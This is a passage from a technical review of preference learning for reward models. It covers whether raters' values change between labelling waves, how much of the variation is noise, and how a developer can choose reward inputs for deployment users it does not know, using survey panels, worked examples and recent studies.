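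Li and colleagues collected similar data to calibrate HorizonBench, asking 160 people to rate the same 52 everyday preferences in seven surveys over 13 weeks. But the published data cover only people who completed all seven, so they can't be used to measure the effect of dropout. They also include no newcomers to compare with repeat participants, so they can't be used to measure the effect of practice. About 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they represent raters well but deployment users poorly.

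The table compares the inputs and the data that each one needs.

| Input | What it separates | What it confuses | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | One wave from another | Population change, value change, new instructions and new prompts | Timestamps |
| Group | One group from another | Value change and turnover inside the group | Each rater's group |
| Rater | One person from another | Value change and the arrival of new raters | Rater identifiers |
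| Group and date | Changes in group shares from changes within groups | Value change and turnover inside the group | Groups and timestamps |
| Age, birth year and date | Trends within cohorts from trends between them | The separate linear effects of the three inputs | Birth years and timestamps |
| Rater and date, no overlap raters | Individuals within one wave | Population change and value change | Identifiers and timestamps |
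| Rater and date, with overlap raters | Differences between raters from changes in those who return | Value change, practice, new instructions and selective dropout | Identifiers that stay the same across waves |
| Rater and date, with the full design | Value change from population change, practice and new instructions | Value change and dropout that depends on it | Overlap raters, newcomers, early repeats and a fixed set of responses |

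## How much the same people change between labelling rounds

Raters who return for a second round answer some comparisons differently. These reversals reflect changed values only if the new answers last. Most of the evidence on how often such changes last comes from opinion surveys that asked the same people the same questions over several years.

### Settled dispositions and active updating

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, describe two ways in which a person's answers could vary. Let yₜ be someone's answer in wave t, and let vₜ stand for whatever influenced it at the time, such as a recent news story. In the active-updating model,

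yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

so each influence becomes part of the starting point for the next answer. In the settled-dispositions model,

yₜ = U + vₜ

where U is the person's fixed baseline. A news story can still move the answer, but its effect is gone by the next wave. A settled disposition need not be a firm opinion, because vₜ can be large. Someone who answers almost at random around a fixed average also fits the second model.

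Two waves aren't enough to tell the models apart. Suppose 100 raters judge the painkiller comparison in three waves. In one case, every rater has a fixed 80% chance of choosing the cautious answer each time. In the other, 32 raters permanently change their answers after the first wave and the other 68 never do.

| | Cautious twice | Cautious, then blunt | Blunt, then cautious | Blunt twice | Changers who keep their new answer in wave 3 |
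|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled dispositions | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 16 of 32 |
| Active updating | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 32 of 32 |

The two cases differ only in the third wave. The figure of one half holds for any fixed probability p that a rater chooses caution, not just 80%, because the orders "cautious, then blunt" and "blunt, then cautious" are equally likely. The third answer repeats the second with probability 1 − p after the first order and p after the other, and these average to one half. Lasting changes raise the share above one half.

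Kiley and Vaisey use a regression that also works for graded answers:

predicted y₃ = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here β measures how predictable the third answer is, and φ is the share of the weight placed on the second answer rather than the first. If views are settled, the first two answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If people update their views, the first answer adds little once the second is known, and φ moves towards 1.

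### What returning survey respondents did

Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 items on attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three panels of American adults between 2006 and 2014. Each panel answered three times over four years. For 75 of the items, about 40%, they found no evidence of updating. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

One item asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Its φ of 0.62 indicates more updating than on most items. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves, and 147 of those kept the new answer in the third. If each had a 50% chance of keeping it, about 129 would have done so, so Kiley and Vaisey count some 18 lasting changes, less than 1% of the sample. This is probably too low, because it applies the 50% chance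 even to people who had changed for good. The 110 who switched back imply that roughly 110 others kept their new answer by chance, which leaves 37 lasting changes, or 1.6%. On either count, most of the 11% who changed their answer had not changed their view.

By Kiley and Vaisey's count, lasting changes involved less than 1% of the sample on most items and never more than 5%.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. They analysed the same 183 items separately in each panel, giving 536 datasets, which their abstract describes as more than 500 questions. They fitted the averages, variances and covariances of all three waves instead of predicting only the third answer. The settled model fitted best in 71% of the datasets and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.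 This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one statistical method, but it adds little on whether the result holds for other people or other questions.

The regression test has two weaknesses that matter for reward models. Errors in recording or understanding a question look exactly like temporary changes, so they pull φ towards 0.5. And φ does not reflect any shift that everyone shares, because the constant α absorbs it. If every rater became slightly less cautious, φ would not change, although a shared date term should capture this kind of value change. Vaisey and Kiley's second method partly addresses the second weakness. A strict model in which nobody updated and the average stayed constant still fitted 83% of the datasets acceptably.

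### Issues on which many people changed

Gay rights were the clearest exception. All six items on the subject showed updating in Kiley and Vaisey's panels. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, followed one of these attitudes over a much longer period. The share of Americans who said sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. Kranjac and Wagmiller used a regression version of the split between rates and composition to divide this change into a part within birth cohorts and a part due to younger cohorts replacing older ones.

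| Period | Change within cohorts (points) | Cohort replacement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

In the first period, the average hardly moved because two changes of similar size cancelled out. A steady pooled rate in preference data could hide offsetting changes in the same way. After 1991 both changes raised the average, and Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute 57% of the rise in the second period and 79% in the third to change within cohorts.

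The survey interviewed different people each time, so these figures describe cohorts, not individuals. In the panels, the same people changed their answers on gay rights and mostly kept the new ones. American opinion on legalising marijuana shifted over the same years, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating among panel members and attribute the shift mainly to generational replacement.

Another exception is confidence in the leaders of the executive branch, which had the highest φ of all 183 items. In the 2008–2012 panel, when a new president took office between the first two waves, φ was 0.95. In the 2010–2014 panel, which fell entirely within one presidency, it was 0.57. The question's wording stayed the same, but the leaders it referred to changed. Something similar happens when raters judge "the assistant's answers" in two waves and the developer replaces the assistant in between.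 Their new ratings may well last, but only because the new assistant remains in use.

Over longer periods, change within cohorts is common. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) analysed 283 variables from the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2018. Differences between cohorts were larger than changes within them for 69% of the variables, but views or behaviour within cohorts still moved in a liberal direction on 48% and in a conservative direction on 11%. This is consistent with the panel results, because a cohort that moves 20 points in 40 years moves on average only 2 points during a four-year panel, and φ would not reflect even that change if everyone moved together.

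Hout's results also suggest that we can learn little about one person from a date. On average, birth cohort and survey year together explained about 4% of the variation in people's answers.

Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) is the strongest challenge to the view that adults rarely change. It uses 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits from six long-running panels in five countries. People changed in lasting ways over their lives, partly depending on their earlier experiences. These changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated a good deal from year to year. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* found that, over 11 years, people who joined the panel before their fifties moved towards more socially focused values, though this shift then seemed to level off.

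The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) argue in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the dispute arose because researchers had asked whether people change instead of how much. The size of the change matters more for a reward model, because a real but tiny change in raters' values would justify neither new labels nor a more complicated model.

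### From years to months

All these studies cover years or decades, while preference datasets usually cover months. Meta's batches for its chat characters, for example, covered September to December of one year.

Lasting change is harder to find when the waves are closer together, because a larger share of the reversals are noise. If 1.6% of people change their view on a question over two years at an even pace, only 0.2% do so in three months. Under the settled model, temporary variation would lead about 11% of people to give a different answer whether the second wave came after three months or two years.

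Preferences about chatbot answers could change faster than opinions on abortion, because people have had much less time to form them and the technology keeps changing. The finding by Chen and colleagues that visitors to Chatbot Arena became more likely to reject both answers supports this possibility, although the visitors were anonymous and may not have been the same people. Change can also be uneven, as the figures on same-sex relationships show. A developer can reasonably use the survey evidence as a starting assumption and correct it with repeated labels.

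### Kidney patients compared again and again

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) collected repeated comparisons over a period closer to that of a labelling project. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the position of the patients shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them.

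Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and 132 of them completed all five. The sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Those who stayed may have been more careful than those who left, so the results could understate how much ordinary raters vary.

The researchers measured how often a person's answer to a repeated comparison differed from that person's most common answer. On average, this happened 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. If a person departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, independently on each occasion, any two of their answers will differ 32% of the time.

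Participants' answers varied more when a comparison was hard for them, when they weighed more features and, less strongly, when they took longer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the variation is not just random noise. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts it even for people whose preferences never change. In that model, a person picks the lower-reward option 5% of the time when the rewards differ by 3 and 38% of the time when they differ by 0.5. The three factors also left a lot unexplained, since the remaining scatter had a standard deviation of 0.12 on a stability scale that runs from 0.5 to 1.

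This measure also ignores the order of the answers. Someone who chooses patient A three times and then patient B three times gets the same score as someone who alternates, although only the first pattern looks like a change of mind. To look for changes over time, the researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session and measured how often two sessions' models agreed on 10,000 random comparisons. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12.

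They then split participants at the median of each measure.

| | Sessions' models agree more | Sessions' models agree less |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers to repeats | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers to repeats | 55 people | 153 people |

The split guarantees that about half the participants count as unstable on each measure, so the table doesn't show how common instability is. It helps show whose answers a reward model will predict badly. Bradley-Terry models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors than the personal models in every group.

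For the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, models trained on one session also became less accurate over later comparisons. The rise in error was significant when the training data came from the first, third or fourth session, and just short of significant for the second (p = 0.06). The rise was smaller in the other groups. Independent noise would make a model equally inaccurate for all later sessions, so something carried over from one session to the next in these participants.

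The change could reflect a shift in moral views, but growing fatigue or familiarity with the task would look the same. People with steadier answers came to rely on fewer features over the sessions, and Keswani and colleagues say this too could reflect either tiredness or a clearer idea of what matters. They think choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and they recommend asking people for their reasons. A follow-up some months later would also help, since even participants who completed all five sessions finished in about eight days on average.

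### Ratings made after using the answer

A rater may also revise a judgement because of later events. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people installed a browser extension that prompted them to rate chatbot conversations soon after they took place. It prompted them to rate a conversation again when an email on a similar topic suggested that they might have acted on the advice. Over two weeks the extension recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, about 44 hours apart on average.

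Trust in the answer fell in 32 cases and rose in 8, with an average drop of 0.38 on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). Relevance ratings changed even more often, but in both directions. Of the five qualities rated, only trust showed a statistically significant change. Five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 23% of the time, so the study mainly demonstrates a way of collecting later judgements.

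The participants' explanations are more informative than the averages. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, then lowered their rating after learning from a colleague that the policy no longer existed. This person presumably wanted accurate answers all along and had found out that this one was wrong. The lower rating isn't a value change, even though it may well last and so pass a test for persistence.

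A date input would handle this badly because the revision depends on how long the rater waited before judging the answer and what they had learned by then, and both can vary among labels collected on the same day. Recording whether the rater had checked or used the answer would be more useful.

### Labels with no preference behind them

Explanations based on population change or value change both rest on the assumption that a label reflects some preference. Inconsistent labelling can also make preferences appear to change, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check for it before personalising a reward model.

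They call an answer a non-attitude if the rater has no opinion, and a constructed preference if the rater forms one on the spot. They distinguish both from genuine preferences, which stay much the same over time and across wordings, and from measurement artefacts, which occur when the task is faulty or the rater doesn't read it properly.

Some people in PRISM rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. The team examined 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference that hadn't fully formed. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That answer could fairly be called either balanced or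 evasive.

These proportions apply only to large inconsistencies, because the team excluded people who gave similar scores twice. In a wider comparison, which included near-identical prompts, scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of PRISM pairs and 36% of pairs from the PluriHarms harm ratings, where the prompts were less alike.

Some of this variation would do no harm in a large dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. Their more troubling result is that the less consistent half of raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average than the other half. The scale may explain part of this, because a rater who gives nearly everything 100 is both severe and consistent. Whatever the cause, a second wave with a larger share of inconsistent raters would look more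 tolerant of harm, and so might one in which the same raters had become careless.

A developer can't easily screen these raters out in advance, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. Repeating items identifies some of them but misses anyone who consistently misreads the task, such as a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting". Repeats are most needed where preferences are weak. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on comparisons that people had marked "much better", because the "slightly better" judgements had proved too unreliable.

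### Testing for persistence first

A model that gives each rater a separate vector in each wave can fit temporary variation as easily as lasting change. In the earlier Kalman filter example, a rater's estimated weight on caution fell from 0.85 to 0.65 because the developer assumed that true weights move by a random step with variance 0.03 between waves. Suppose the developer got that figure from two waves of labels, by measuring the variance of the change in raters' weights and allowing for sampling error. Passing moods would produce the same figure if they shifted raters' weights with a variance of 0.015 in each wave and were unrelated from one wave to the next. The second wave would then be a noisier measurement of an unchanged weight, and the estimate should have fallen only to 0.79.

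A third wave of labelling distinguishes lasting changes from temporary ones. The variance of the difference between the first and third waves doubles from 0.03 to 0.06 if the changes last and accumulate, but stays at 0.03 if they are temporary.

The developer can first run a cheaper check by showing raters some comparisons twice within a session, as Keswani and colleagues did. If raters contradict themselves as often within a session as between waves, the reversals between waves are not evidence that their preferences changed. Swapping the positions of the two responses makes raters less likely to simply remember what they chose.

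If reversals are more common between waves, the next step is to count how many persist in a third wave. If 200 returning raters each judge 20 fixed comparisons and 10% of their answers change between the first two waves, there are 400 changes. If all are temporary, about 200 should still persist by chance, with a standard error of 10 if they are independent. If a tenth of the 400 are lasting, about 220 should persist, which is barely detectable. Changes by the same rater tend to be correlated, so the real margin of error is wider, and a small project may not be able to run the test.

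The count can miss a change that all raters share, for the same reason that φ does, so the developer also needs to check whether the average moved in the second wave and stayed there in the third. The settled model allows the average to move temporarily, for instance after a news story.

The right treatment depends on the kind of change found. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent labels more weight, as NS-DPO does, when developers have reason to follow the changes, and using training methods designed for noisy labels when the variation is random. If the changes don't persist, a fixed vector for each rater, fitted to all waves together, gives old labels full weight and averages out more of the noise. If they persist on only a few topics, as in the opinion surveys, the developer can let the date affect those topics and hold the rest of each rater's preferences constant.

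## Choosing rewards when the deployment users are unknown

A conditioned reward model needs both a rater and a date as inputs before it can score a response. Most deployment users were never raters, so even a good vector for every rater doesn't settle which vector to use for them. The safer default for the date is the most recent well-labelled wave of data collection. The developer has at least six options for the rater.

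| Option | What the developer must know | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the training raters | Nothing about the users | Users unlike the typical rater |
| Reweight groups to match the users | Each rater's group, and each group's share of the users | People who disagree with the raters standing in for their group |
| Pick a jury | Enough raters for every seat, and a reason for the mix | Users whose views have few seats |
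| Protect the worst-off group | How well each answer suits each group | Mostly the other groups |
| Infer the user's group | A signal that predicts the group, and how often it is right | Misclassified users, and unusual members of the right group |
| Ask the user | Which questions are informative | Every user, in time and disclosure |

Inferring and asking tailor the scores to the user. The other four options produce one set of scores for everybody.

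### Why averaging is not neutral

A pooled model already averages over its raters, but it averages their votes and not the strength of their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity or the date. They proved that with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen responses, a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count:

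B(y) = the average, over alternatives y′, of P(a random rater prefers y to y′)

The name comes from a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many rivals the voters rank below it.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users prefer other content by a reward difference of 0.6, and the other 20% prefer the grant information by 4. The average difference favours the grant information, since 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. But the pooled choice rate for it is 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 35% = 48%, so a pooled model ranks it below the other content. Doubling the poorer students' preference to 8 would hardly change the pooled rate, because they already choose the grant information almost every time.

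Averaging rewards isn't neutral either, because it gives people with intense preferences more influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The two rankings agree when raters' departures from the average follow the same distribution for every response. That is plausible when the departures come from careless clicking, but not when some responses are more divisive than others.

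A Borda ranking also depends on which alternatives the raters saw. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three answers.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

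Answer 2 has the highest average. A pooled model ranks it first if answer 3 makes up 2% of the alternatives in the comparisons, but ranks answer 1 first if answer 3 makes up 4%. The pooled ranking could also change between waves if a new chat model writes a slightly different mix of responses, even if the raters and their values stay the same. Using rewards estimated from 19 Pew surveys, Shirali and colleagues found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions and the top choice for 136.

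Both teams prove that no method can, in general, recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons. A developer who knows which rater made each comparison can learn each rater's reward and average them. In a low-rank model, the reward w_n · V(x, y) is linear in the rater vector w_n, so entering the average rater vector gives exactly the average reward. The network in jury learning isn't linear in the rater vector, so the developer has to average its predictions for individual raters.

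Methods such as DPO, which train the language model without a reward model, need more comparisons to reach the same result. In the painkiller example, the reward difference between the cautious and blunt answers is 1.39 for group A and −0.41 for group B, an average of 0.49. Suppose one person from each group judges every pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which they agree. Both choose caution 32% of the time and both choose bluntness 12% of the time. Caution therefore wins 73% of the agreed pairs, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.98, exactly twice the average. The developer can therefore recover the average, but has to discard 56% of the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and finds the right policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree.

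The practical importance of this is less clear. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations respectively. An ordinary pooled reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test comparisons, and one trained only on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%.

### Which groups existing reward models favour

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. For each question, Elle converted a model's rewards for the possible answers into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

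Overall agreement with people depended mainly on the model. In a similar test on PRISM, agreement with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the models tended to favour the same groups, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between two models' orderings of the groups. They agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and least with some religious groups and people at the political extremes.

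The method could explain part of this pattern. A model that gives all the answers similar rewards produces nearly equal percentages, which will be closest to those of groups whose members disagree most with each other. The study also can't separate the effect of pooling from that of the underlying language models, and Elle collected most of the data in 2024. Still, the study shows that a developer who adopts an existing reward model shouldn't assume that it represents an average user.

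### Weights, juries and the worst-off group

If the developer knows who the users are, the simplest correction is to reweight the labels. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) uses the standard formula from survey research:

weight for a group = its share of the target population / its share of the raters

The method then duplicates labels in proportion to these weights. In the first wave of the painkiller example, group A supplied 75% of the labels. If half the users belong to each group, A's labels get a weight of 0.67 and B's a weight of 2, which lowers the estimated rate for the cautious answer from 70% to 60%. Uneven weights reduce precision, so 1,000 labels are about as informative as 750 equally weighted ones. If the user base later shifts to 75% B, the developer can recalculate the weights and get an estimate of 50% without collecting new labels.

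*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* adapts the method citizens' assemblies use to choose members, a lottery with demographic quotas. One version trains only on a panel of raters drawn this way. The other keeps all the raters and weights each by their chance of being drawn, which the paper proves is equivalent to averaging over all possible panels. This second version discards fewer labels and doesn't depend on a single draw.

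A panel that represents a country may not represent a chatbot's users, and developers often know little about their users' demographics. Reweighting can't help someone whose views differ from those of the raters in their group. It changes only the weight of each label, so a pooled model trained on the reweighted data still ranks responses by Borda count.

A jury with six seats for each group would give the same 60% for the cautious answer. The seats don't have to match the user base, but if they don't, the developer would have to defend the mix.

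Protecting the worst-off group leads to a different policy. The cautious answer suits 80% of A but only 40% of B. A system that gives each answer half the time suits 50% of both groups, and no other mixture gives the worse-off group a higher rate. Compared with always giving the cautious answer, this lowers A's rate by 30 points, raises B's by 10, and lowers the overall rate from 60% to 50%.

That calculation uses choice rates because rewards learned from comparisons have no common zero across groups, so they can't be used to tell which group is worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted averages, plus a constant, avoid this kind of ambiguity. A developer can still favour a disadvantaged group by giving it a larger weight.

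*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) aims for policies that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. In the painkiller example, always being cautious, always being blunt and every mixture of the two meet this standard, so the developer still has to choose among them.

Developers can also protect people without knowing which groups they belong to. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response, then score the response by a low quantile of that distribution. This penalises responses that some raters would strongly dislike, which leaves users who would have liked those responses worse off. They tested the method on data that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. An ordinary model gave the harmful response a higher reward on 25% of prompts designed to elicit one.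 Scoring by the lowest 1% of the distribution reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### Acting on a guessed type

Suppose again that half the users are type A and half are type B, and that 80% of type A and 40% of type B prefer the cautious answer. Giving everyone the cautious answer satisfies 60% of users. If the system knew each user's type, it could give each type the answer most of its members prefer and satisfy 70%, but here it can only guess the type.

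If the guess is right with probability q for both types, and the system always acts on it, the rates are

- type A: 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q
- type B: 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The average is 0.3 + 0.4q, which exceeds 60% only when q is above 75%.

| Policy | Type A satisfied | Type B satisfied | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious answer for everyone | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Guess, right 65% of the time | 59% | 53% | 56% |
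| Guess, right 75% of the time | 65% | 55% | 60% |
| Guess, right 90% of the time | 74% | 58% | 66% |
| Type known | 80% | 60% | 70% |

At the break-even point, 15 points of satisfaction have moved from A to B but the average is unchanged, so a developer who looks only at the average would miss the shift.

The system does better if it uses the probability that a user is type B instead of treating its guess about the user's type as certain. If that probability is p, the cautious answer has a 0.8 − 0.4p chance of suiting the user. This chance drops below 0.5 only when p is above 0.75, so the system should give the blunt answer only then.

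Suppose the system can predict the type of half its users with 90% accuracy and does no better than chance on the rest, for an overall accuracy of 70%. Acting on every prediction satisfies 58% of users. Acting only on the confident predictions and giving everyone else the cautious answer satisfies 63%. This benefit depends on the probabilities being accurate. As shown earlier, demographic attributes often predict poorly for raters the model hasn't seen, so a developer should measure q on new people before using it.

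### Asking a new user

A few comparisons from the user can replace the guess. Suppose a new user judges some test comparisons that divide the types in the same way, with type A users choosing the cautious answer 80% of the time and type B users 40%. The system then updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule and gives the blunt answer if the probability of B exceeds 75%.

| Comparisons from the user | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
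|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users satisfied | 60.0% | 60.0% | 62.4% | 63.4% | 65.1% | 67.4% |

The first comparison is useless because a blunt choice raises the probability of B from 50% to exactly 75%, which isn't enough to change the answer. Five comparisons give about half of the possible ten-point gain.

More informative questions could reveal a new user's preferences faster. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks users directly how much they want features such as humour, formal definitions or worked examples. Its method, CAPE, first uses other people's complete answers to learn which preferences go together. It represents a new user by a few unknown numbers, updates its estimates of them after each reply, and then asks the question that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. Someone who rejects a conversational tone,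 for example, may next get a question about formal definitions. After five questions, CAPE predicts the user's remaining preferences, and a language model writes an answer to match.

The scores below put an answer written with no information about the user at 0 and one written with full knowledge at 100.

| Type of problem | Average user's preferences, no questions | Questions chosen by reinforcement learning | CAPE, five questions |
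|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social reasoning | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |

CAPE gained 4 to 6 points over asking no questions, and using the average user's preferences had already achieved more than 70% of the possible improvement. Choosing questions cleverly reduced the number needed by only about one compared with choosing them at random, so most of the gain came from the learned correlations. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions did worse than asking none on three of the four kinds of problem. All the users were simulated and answered consistently. Real people would be less consistent, and some would stop answering.

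In-context reward adaptation tries to learn from a new person's choices without fitting a separate vector. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, give a transformer a few of the person's comparisons as examples and have it predict the next one. In the simplified version that they analyse, the model summarises M examples as

m = (1/M) Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

where zⱼ is +1 or −1 depending on the choice and dⱼ is the difference between the two options' features. It then applies one fixed linear transformation to m. This can't work for everybody, because choice rates level off as preferences get stronger, so m isn't proportional to the person's true weights. Some error remains even with unlimited examples.

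Sun and colleagues propose recording how long people take to choose. In a standard model of decision-making, people choose faster when their preference is stronger, and dividing the average choice by the average response time gives a number proportional to the reward difference. They tested this with GPT-2 on 42 people who chose between pairs of snacks, and measured accuracy for people unlike those in the training data.

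| Examples from the new person | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 58.1% | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| Choices and response times | 60.5% | 66.7% | 70.5% |

Sun and colleagues' proof that adaptation from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible" covers only the simplified transformer. Ordinary logistic regression can recover a new rater's weights from choices alone, given enough varied comparisons. The experiment was easier than a true cold start because the participants had already rated every food and the model used those ratings as features. With chatbot answers, response times would partly depend on how long the answers were and how fast the person read.

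### Starting before the first answer

Before a user has answered anything, the developer has only a prior about what that user prefers. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) gets this prior from a language model. The model estimates quantities such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour, and the method converts these estimates into weights that later choices can update.

Across seven datasets on travel, cars, beer and credit cards, this method predicted people's first choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed prior. The largest gain somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the uninformed prior scored 21.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. On three datasets, the accuracy advantage disappeared after a single observed choice.

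Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated that a developer would have to survey between about 6 and 40 people to get a prior as good as the language model's, judged by the quality of the predicted probabilities. Describing the user to the language model raised accuracy on three datasets and lowered it on four, so much of the prior's benefit came from the model's general knowledge of the task. A developer with preference data from hundreds of raters already has a better prior. A language model's prior would be most useful for a new kind of question that no rater has judged.

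The prior can also come from earlier users. Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild*, recommend quiz questions to groups of students who all join at once. Their method finds types of student in an earlier cohort and estimates how common each type is in each faculty. It initially models a new student as a mixture of these types, then updates the mixture using the student's answers.

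One of their simulations closely resembles the painkiller example. A user's faculty implied a 65% chance that the user was one type and a 35% chance that they were a type with opposite preferences. Treating the likelier type as certain gave an average reward of 0.609 per question over the whole campaign, worse than the 0.639 from starting with no prior. Users of the less likely type got 0.506. Keeping the 65/35 mixture and updating it gave 0.669 overall and 0.653 for the less likely type.

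Data from old cohorts can mislead, as can data from old raters. When the earlier cohort's preferences didn't help predict the new one's, the prior still slightly improved average early results, but it made the worst-served users worse off. Lebedeva and colleagues also ran a 25-day trial with 713 registered participants. Among the 52 whose progress they could compare in their main analysis, students given personalised questions improved by 6 percentage points more than those given random ones. In two broader analyses, the difference was about 3 points and not statistically significant. The trial is weak evidence for reward models because it measured correct answers rather than preferences.

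### What the extra inputs cost

Every extra input divides the labels into smaller sets. Raj's reward model used 26,876 PRISM comparisons from 1,391 people, or about 19 each. If all of them concerned one question on which opinion was split 60–40, the standard error would be 0.3 percentage points for the pooled rate and 11 for one person's rate. A separate estimate for each person would then be less accurate than the pooled rate unless people typically differed from it by more than 11 points. Shrinkage and shared reward functions reduce this error, but they rely on the assumption that people resemble one another.

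Conditioning on the rater also requires the developer to record who gave which label. To separate value change from population change, the developer has to keep these records across waves, perhaps for years. Replacing names with codes helps, but a rare combination of age, education and occupation can still identify someone, and a rater vector is itself a profile of that person's values. Some purposes require less information. Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person is enough to estimate how much people disagree about a response. A developer could store those links without any lasting identifier, but then couldn't follow anyone into the next wave.

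The law restricts some of the most useful attributes. Article 9 of the EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. The exceptions include explicit consent and, with safeguards, scientific research. Article 9 therefore applies to political affiliation and LGBTQ status, the two attributes that most helped one language model predict toxicity ratings. Inferring these two may not avoid the prohibition, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Article 9 also covers data that reveal such characteristics indirectly. Age, gender and education are subject only to the regulation's general rules.

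Giving users what their group supposedly wants can also harm them. If the system gives everyone in group B the blunt answer, the 40% who would have preferred the cautious one never get to choose it, so their later behaviour may never correct the mistake. When Elle added a description of a demographic group to the prompt, the reward models did not reliably move closer to that group's opinions, and two of them became more likely to reward stereotypes. The experiment with swapped prompts showed that leaving out the group input doesn't remove the risk. Bose and colleagues recommend telling users when a system has inferred their preferences and letting them correct the inference.

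For some questions, preferences shouldn't determine the answer. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be better where truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, a user who asks about mixing painkillers with alcohol needs the warning even if they like blunt answers, and the system can adapt its tone without leaving the warning out.

### When a pooled model is good enough

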